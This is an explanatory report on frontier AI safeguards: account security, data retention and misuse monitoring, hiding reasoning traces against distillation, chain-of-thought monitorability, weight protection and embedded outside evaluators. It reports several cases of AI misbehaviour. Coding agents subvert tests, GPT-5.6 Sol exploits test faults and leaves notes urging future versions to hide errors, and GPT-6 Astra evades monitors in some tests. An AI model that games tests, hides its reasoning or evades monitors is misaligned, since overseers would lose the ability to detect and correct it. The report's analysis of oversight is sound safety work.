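An approved user's account is more attractive to thieves because it gives access to a model that will help with attacks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved business customers' stolen credentials. OpenAI protects individual members mainly with hardware keys, which work only with the genuine website, so a thief cannot collect a reusable password through a fake login page. OpenAI also turns off password sign-in and the usual email recovery for these accounts. These measures make theft harder, but a member who loses every key and recovery code may also lose the account.

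Anthropic requires API keys to be replaced every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. A fast attack could finish within that time, as the Hugging Face intrusion shows. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic no longer allows long-lived keys for Defense Access and recommends a system that issues temporary credentials instead.

None of these measures stops an approved employee who intends harm, a weakness they share with the locked cockpit door. They also do not prevent a model from doing damage that its user did not ask for. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards carries risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak members to run such models in isolated environments without access to sensitive systems, and to have an automated reviewer check risky actions before the model carries them out.

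### Monitoring and confidentiality

To detect misuse by someone who has passed the checks, an AI company has to monitor how that person uses the model. An attacker might use one account to map a target company's network, another to ask about a flaw in its login software and a third to write a program that copies files. Each request might look like ordinary work. A monitoring system can connect them only if it has kept the earlier ones.

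Many businesses want zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have legal duties to limit who sees their information. Security teams also have reason to limit access, because their prompts can contain passwords or describe unfixed flaws. A provider that stored such prompts from thousands of defenders would be an attractive target for attackers.

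Anthropic first prioritised monitoring. In April 2026 the application form for its verification program, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. In June the company required all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the stored data and to log every time staff looked at it. Anthropic later said that customers generally understood the reason for this rule, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use under it.

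In August, OpenAI proposed a different solution called Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer keeps the prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems search them for patterns across related requests. If the systems find possible misuse, the customer gets a full alert, but OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity. The customer can then share the content, for example to appeal a penalty. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

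Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse over time and send their findings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

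In these systems, "zero data retention" means only that the provider's employees cannot read the records. The records still exist, and the provider's software still analyses them, so the customer has to trust that the software sends back no more than promised.

Having the customer investigate should work well when an outsider has stolen its credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is less reassuring when the attacker is the customer or someone on its security team. OpenAI's system partly addresses this by sending OpenAI a signal it can use to decide on penalties. Anthropic says its filters and enforcement systems still apply to customers whose data it does not retain, though it will have less material for a human investigation.

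Anthropic still requires data retention by default, although some coverage, such as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, gave the impression that it had abandoned the rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for every Fable and Mythos model up to version 5.2. The company then deletes the data unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Eligible businesses can get a temporary exemption for internal use until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must also accept data retention unless they have this exemption.

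OpenAI treats zero data retention and Daybreak membership as separate approvals. A project that has zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention, so a confidentiality agreement that covers today's models may not cover later ones.

### The US restriction on Claude Fable 5

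On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The order applied to people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

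Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available. It later said that the order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

The order did not closely fit that problem. An American could have used the same method, and many of the foreigners who lost access had no interest in cyberattacks. The order fit even less well for Mythos 5. Its users were partners Anthropic had selected, and they already had the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so they had no use for a method of evading them. The government may have had other reasons for keeping Mythos 5 from foreigners, but it did not state them in its letter. Meanwhile, the defenders in Project Glasswing lost a tool they were using to secure critical software.

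On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, about 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated their access with the government.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic added the new filter against the Amazon method and promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research.

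Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would probably score low on the first measure, since Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results. An agreed scale might have helped both sides judge whether the report justified withdrawing the model, although a scale drafted by AI developers and their partners may not satisfy a government.

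None of these changes clearly solved the nationality problem. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to address the government's concerns about foreign users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. An identity scheme could make a future order less disruptive by letting a company cut off some users instead of all of them. It would work best for individuals who have shown a passport. When an organisation is the approved member, its administrators choose which employees get access, so the AI company may not know their nationalities.

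The government also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, and in late June OpenAI released it only to a small group of approved customers. Axios described the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment in which the government's role in evaluating models before release was still unsettled. Anthropic called for regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers and let defenders know in advance what access they could rely on.

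## Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent copying

A customer who passes every identity check can still copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The reasoning that many models write before they answer is especially useful for this, and OpenAI has withheld it from users since 2024. But this reasoning also helps reviewers notice when a model misbehaves, so withholding it leaves people outside the company with less evidence about the model's safety.

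### What reviewers learn from a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. The model may use it to break a problem into steps, or to drop one method and try another. OpenAI trained its o1 model to work this way. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a US mathematics competition with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

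A reasoning trace can reveal misconduct that isn't visible in the finished work. In 2025 OpenAI described coding tasks in which an agent sometimes subverted the automatic tests its program had to pass, instead of writing the program properly. A monitor that read the agent's trace as well as its actions and final output was very successful at flagging this. Someone who saw only that the program had passed might have accepted it.

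OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Reasoning traces are probably most informative on difficult tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work which found that a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed when a task is hard enough.

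### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts in a field whose abilities it wants to copy, such as programming. It keeps the good answers, such as programs that run correctly, and fine-tunes the student on them. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each fragment of text in those answers. The developer may then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. The teacher can supply the tasks or grade the attempts.

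The student can learn more from a trace than from the answer alone. Suppose the prompt is 17 × 24. The student learns little about multiplying other numbers from the answer, 408, but it can reuse the method in a trace that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then adds them.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues for protecting exact traces on these grounds. The company trained student models on coding and defensive security work. O'Shei (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

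### OpenAI's decision to show a summary

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. It hoped one day to check traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It argued that this would work only if the model could express its reasoning unaltered, so the company could not train the trace to comply with its policies or please users. It also did not want to show users a trace without that training.

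OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages, and trained the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Users who asked o1 about its reasoning risked a ban from ChatGPT, according to Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024).

In the same announcement, OpenAI says it taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. This seems to conflict with its promise to leave the trace alone, unless it taught the rules without penalising what the model wrote while considering them. The announcement does not explain how OpenAI separated the two. On difficult harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, an early version of o1 answered safely 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, and it was no more likely to refuse harmless borderline requests. Reasoning may therefore make a model both safer and more secure, although the two models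 also differed in other ways.

Whether other developers hide a model's reasoning depends partly on whether they publish its weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read everything it writes, including its reasoning trace. O'Shei suggests that treating traces as proprietary may be becoming the default among the leading developers of closed models.

### The copying that Anthropic reported

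In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
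| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, as many as a busy legitimate customer might make, and a single prompt could look harmless. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts and, in DeepSeek's case, by shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

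Two of the companies tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. But Anthropic mentions no such attempt by MiniMax, which accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges. A company that wants to copy coding skills can learn much from the code itself, so hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

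Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Its post does not reproduce this evidence or include a response from the companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusation, because it competes with all three companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. It cites the campaigns as further support for those limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed the accusation in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to the false accounts, the breaches of its terms and competitors' use of the outputs.

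The safety argument against this kind of copying is that the student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because the copier chooses the training examples and has little reason to include refusals. If the copier publishes the student's weights, nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic's post reports no safety tests of the three companies' models.

In response, Anthropic built filters to detect copying, including attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, and shared technical clues with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. It tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most, so honest students, researchers and founders now face stricter checks too.

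OpenAI has concentrated on keeping the reasoning trace from leaking. Filters now check what its models send to outside tools, and the system discards earlier reasoning if a user edits the messages that came before it. O'Shei reported that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the test was realistic, honest users of GPT-6 Astra could not see traces that a determined copier had a good chance of obtaining.

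### Keeping the trace informative

A company that shows customers the raw reasoning trace has a commercial reason to make it presentable, and might train the model to avoid rude, confused or alarming passages. The model could then learn to leave out passages that would have warned a reviewer, without behaving any better. A company that hides the trace has less reason to train the model this way, so hiding it to prevent copying can also help the company's own safety staff.

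Hiding the trace is not strictly necessary for this purpose, since a company could publish raw traces, including embarrassing ones, and still refrain from training on them. Hiding the trace from customers is also not enough, because training may still reward or penalise what it contains. Developers use automated graders, programs that score a model's work during reinforcement learning. If the trace is included in what a grader scores, the model may learn to write whatever scores highly.

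In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for this stage of training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. One rule is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI said the guidelines were early and that it expected to change them, so they do not show that it has always followed the rule.

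Anthropic's experience shows how easily such a separation can fail. The company disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of its Claude Mythos model's traces to the part of the training system that assigns rewards. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding an earlier error, which had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces.

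### Newer models are harder to monitor

A trace may become less informative even if no customer or grader sees it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and in some tests it evaded OpenAI's monitors. These findings came mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

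In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on traces, some of the decline could be due to less informative traces rather than better behaviour.

Fortune (2026) reported a separate concern about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing out the steps. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted in TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026).

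Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two abilities that make models harder to monitor: solving problems without a written trace and controlling what a trace contains. Models that predicted text better after initial training needed the trace less, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more capable. Keeping graders away from the trace would therefore address only one of several causes of this difficulty.

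### Relying on the developer's word

OpenAI published these unfavourable findings voluntarily, and Anthropic did the same with its training errors. Outsiders who see only summaries could hardly have discovered either. They also cannot tell whether a summary leaves out something important, because they have nothing to compare it with.

O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning traces because customers pay for the text and need it to supervise agents on long tasks. He concedes that traces are not completely reliable, but says they often give the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without them, a customer may find out only after the agent has deleted something. The provider may also be monitoring the agent, but it knows less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to do.

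In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) from competing companies, including Pachocki, foresaw part of this problem and described readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. TNW reported that they asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results along with their methods and limitations, and consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model. Outsiders could use the published results to track a decline in monitorability, but the developer would still be running the tests on traces that nobody else had seen.

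### Options between hiding and publishing

A developer could give approved researchers raw traces while withholding them from the public. Whether this makes copying easier depends on how many traces the researchers need. If one trace in 100 shows a particular fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.99^300). That is far fewer than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, the smallest of the three campaigns. But if the fault appears in one trace in 10,000, the researchers need about 30,000 traces for the same chance, and that many could be useful to a copier. Someone other than the developer would also have to draw the sample, because the developer could leave out the worst traces.

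For studying rare faults, letting researchers examine the traces on the developer's own systems is safer than handing out copies, though the developer chooses who gets access. OpenAI has begun something similar by having outside evaluators work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers' intentions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

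Automated scoring could tell more people about the quality of a model's reasoning traces without releasing them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes using a general-purpose language model to rate traces for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The method is cheap, and an outside body could run it on the developer's servers and publish only the scores. High scores would not prove that a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, since a clear and complete explanation can still be false.

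Customers need warnings about their own agents more than they need statistics about a model. A provider could run a monitor over the hidden reasoning and alert the customer when the agent seems to depart from its instructions, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing alerts customers to possible misuse. The customer would supply the instructions and set the monitor's sensitivity. Someone trying to copy the model would learn little from occasional alerts, but the customer would still have to trust the provider's monitor.

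All of these arrangements depend on traces remaining readable, and a developer might give up readability for a faster or cheaper model if its competitors did. Fortune reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Kokotajlo warned that others might pursue designs that make reasoning less legible even if OpenAI went no further with them.

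## Protecting model weights while letting outsiders inspect them

Most of a developer's other safeguards work only if its model weights stay secret. Filters, identity checks and monitors of hidden reasoning run on the developer's machines, so they have no effect on a stolen copy of the model. But secrecy also shuts out independent researchers who could check whether the model is safe. In November 2026 Anthropic described new computing clusters that should make its weights harder to steal, and OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its unreleased models. Developers of open-weight models instead let anyone inspect or use the weights.

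### What a thief can do with stolen weights

When someone uses a model through an ordinary account, the developer can block a request, keep a record of it, close the account or withdraw the model. A thief who has copied the weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters or records. The model's learned refusals are part of the weights, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can't repair the stolen copy or switch it off.

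Leaving material about dangerous viruses out of the training data can still give some protection after a model is stolen, because the model will contain little information about those viruses. The thief could train the model further on such material, but would have to obtain it first.

Running a large model takes many expensive chips, so stolen weights are worth most to governments and other organisations that already have those chips. Governments are also the hardest attackers to keep out.

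### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sorted 38 ways to steal weights into nine categories. Some categories cover familiar kinds of hacking, such as running unauthorised code or using stolen credentials. Others cover getting into the building, bribing or threatening an employee, or tampering with equipment before the developer buys it. A developer that defends well against one category may still be exposed to another. Encrypting the weights, for example, does not stop an administrator who has the key from stealing them.

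The report also defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably withstand:

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

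The scale measures resistance to theft and nothing else. A developer could reach level 5 with a model that deceives its users.

A later RAND report extends the framework to algorithmic insights, which are discoveries about how to build and train models. These are harder to protect than weights. If the only connection out of a building carries one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice, but an insight may fit in a sentence. RAND notes that insights exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. It still considers the problem manageable, and suggests that most leading developers may already follow the measures it recommends at the lower levels.

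### Anthropic's restricted clusters

Anthropic now has highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The clusters are meant to make it harder for hackers to steal the weights and the technology behind them. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, the kind of information that RAND considers hard to keep in one place.

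Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is unclear from this total how many would have helped someone steal a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the scale was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If so, a developer that has not searched as thoroughly probably has many undiscovered flaws.

The company is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own versions, partly written by Claude. This reduces the risk from attackers who tamper with a supplier's product. But a model now helps write the software that protects models, so a misaligned model could introduce a security flaw.

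Mathur's article gives no figure for how much the clusters slow research, but it reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to its wider safety and security effort, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Part of this effort goes to alignment and monitoring, so protecting weights doesn't account for all of the reassignments and delay. Researchers in a restricted environment probably also lose time whenever they need permission to copy a file or bring in a new tool.

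### What evaluators learn from deeper access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, distinguishes several kinds of access. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. "White-box" access also lets the evaluator inspect the weights and internal computations and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as code, training data and internal test results. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, and that technical, physical and legal protections can limit the risk of leaks.

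#### Outputs

A June 2026 evaluation shows how much an evaluator can learn from a model's outputs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API before release. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to estimate how long a software task the model could complete, but the model often exploited faults in the tests. In one task it hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to get information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

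METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. METR could tell from the outputs that the model cheated, but not whether OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating. It noted that test prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

#### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An evaluator can look for patterns in them that tend to accompany, for example, deception or the recognition that a task is a test. This could help with evaluation awareness, the problem that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The evidence is indirect, because a pattern that accompanied deception in one set of examples may mean something else in others.

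#### Training records

Training records can show when a behaviour began and whether the developer's rewards encouraged it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, mentions an example published by OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If a developer trained a model to stop doing this before release, an evaluator who tested only the finished model would see no sign that it had happened.

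Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before any release. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, and testing the model alone can't show whether monitors cover every use of it or what staff do after an alert.

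#### What each kind of access exposes

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and raw reasoning | How the model behaves in the tests chosen | Material for training a copy |
| Activations | Whether internal signals match the model's visible behaviour | The weights, if the evaluator receives a copy of them |
| Training records | How a behaviour arose and what the developer did about it | Data, rewards and methods that a competitor could reuse |
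| Staff and internal procedures | Whether safeguards work in daily use | Unannounced plans and known weaknesses |

An evaluator can study a model's activations without holding its weights if the analysis runs on the developer's servers and only the results leave. Training records are harder to protect this way, because evaluators have to read them and will remember what they read. Deeper access therefore need not make weight theft much easier, but it does make it easier for algorithmic insights to leak.

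Access is also of little use without enough time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' findings often omitted key details or were wrong.

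Outsiders may also want to use a model for their own safety research. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing gap between the models available to a developer's employees and those available to everyone else. It argues that closing the gap would let outside researchers put large amounts of AI labour into safety work. This work mostly requires the model's outputs, which expose fewer of the developer's secrets than deeper access would. However, a thief who stole an account could use an unreleased model.

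### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates a plan that Amodei published in September. The plan's first step is for AI companies to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with "employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this step, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

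OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. According to the company's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. The four organisations have different tasks:

| Organisation | What it examines | What it can use |
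|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and results, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, safety documents |
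| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems, analysed with Goodfire's own software |

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. UA.News reported that the team's material includes rewards from training runs and available reasoning traces.

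OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's two planned reports, according to thezvi. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, even if it cannot publish the evidence.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes a true account hard to use when there is no written record.

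#### Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for six weeks of work starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and supplies their devices, workspace and computing power. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment. It may ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

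Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. The committee therefore gets the evidence it needs to act, but the public remains uninformed about internal use, the stage of development that Apollo considers especially risky.

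#### METR and Goodfire

METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. thezvi reported that METR and OpenAI had also preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but had not settled its scope. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

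#### How the terms changed during 2026

The November agreements give evaluators more control over what they publish than they had earlier in the year. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, but each developer decided what non-public information METR could disclose. Under the new terms, Transluce has editorial control and OpenAI can request only certain kinds of redaction.

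OpenAI had published its principles for such work in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay can improve security, since a public description of a gap in a monitor could help someone exploit it. But a delay without a deadline could also hide an embarrassing finding.

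### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR had offered a more exact standard in October, writing that outside experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

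Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. Evaluators cannot ask for records about a problem they don't know exists, and Von Arx argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

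Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what evaluators could investigate, or set different terms for each evaluator. thezvi, who welcomed the programme as a first step, pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers also criticised the terms and considered the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already made a public commitment. The three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and thezvi reported that OpenAI had fired them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside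 safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees less willing to speak to evaluators.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use a set procedure to get an official statement about something they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of outside assurance, wrote that the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord may have been easier to satisfy than Altman's promise.

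The disagreement was still unresolved in December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion.

Some of OpenAI's restrictions have a clear security purpose. Screening the evaluators and keeping their work on company devices makes it harder for a spy to join the team or carry away files. The list of approved employees is harder to justify on security grounds. It may keep evaluators away from unrelated trade secrets, but it also lets OpenAI keep them away from staff with complaints.

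Evaluators are also only one of many ways secrets can leak. EconoTimes ran a headline about a Financial Times report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems were highly vulnerable to nation-state hackers. If so, giving a few screened researchers access probably adds little to the existing danger.

Anthropic promised broader access in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, a task that OpenAI's four assessments did not include. Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun. He also wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, so that access would no longer depend on what each company chose to offer.

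### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can examine its activations, fine-tune it and publish what they find without anyone's approval. Users can run it privately, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when it analysed the attack on its systems. But the developer can still withhold the training records that embedded evaluators want, so outsiders may find a fault without learning how it arose.

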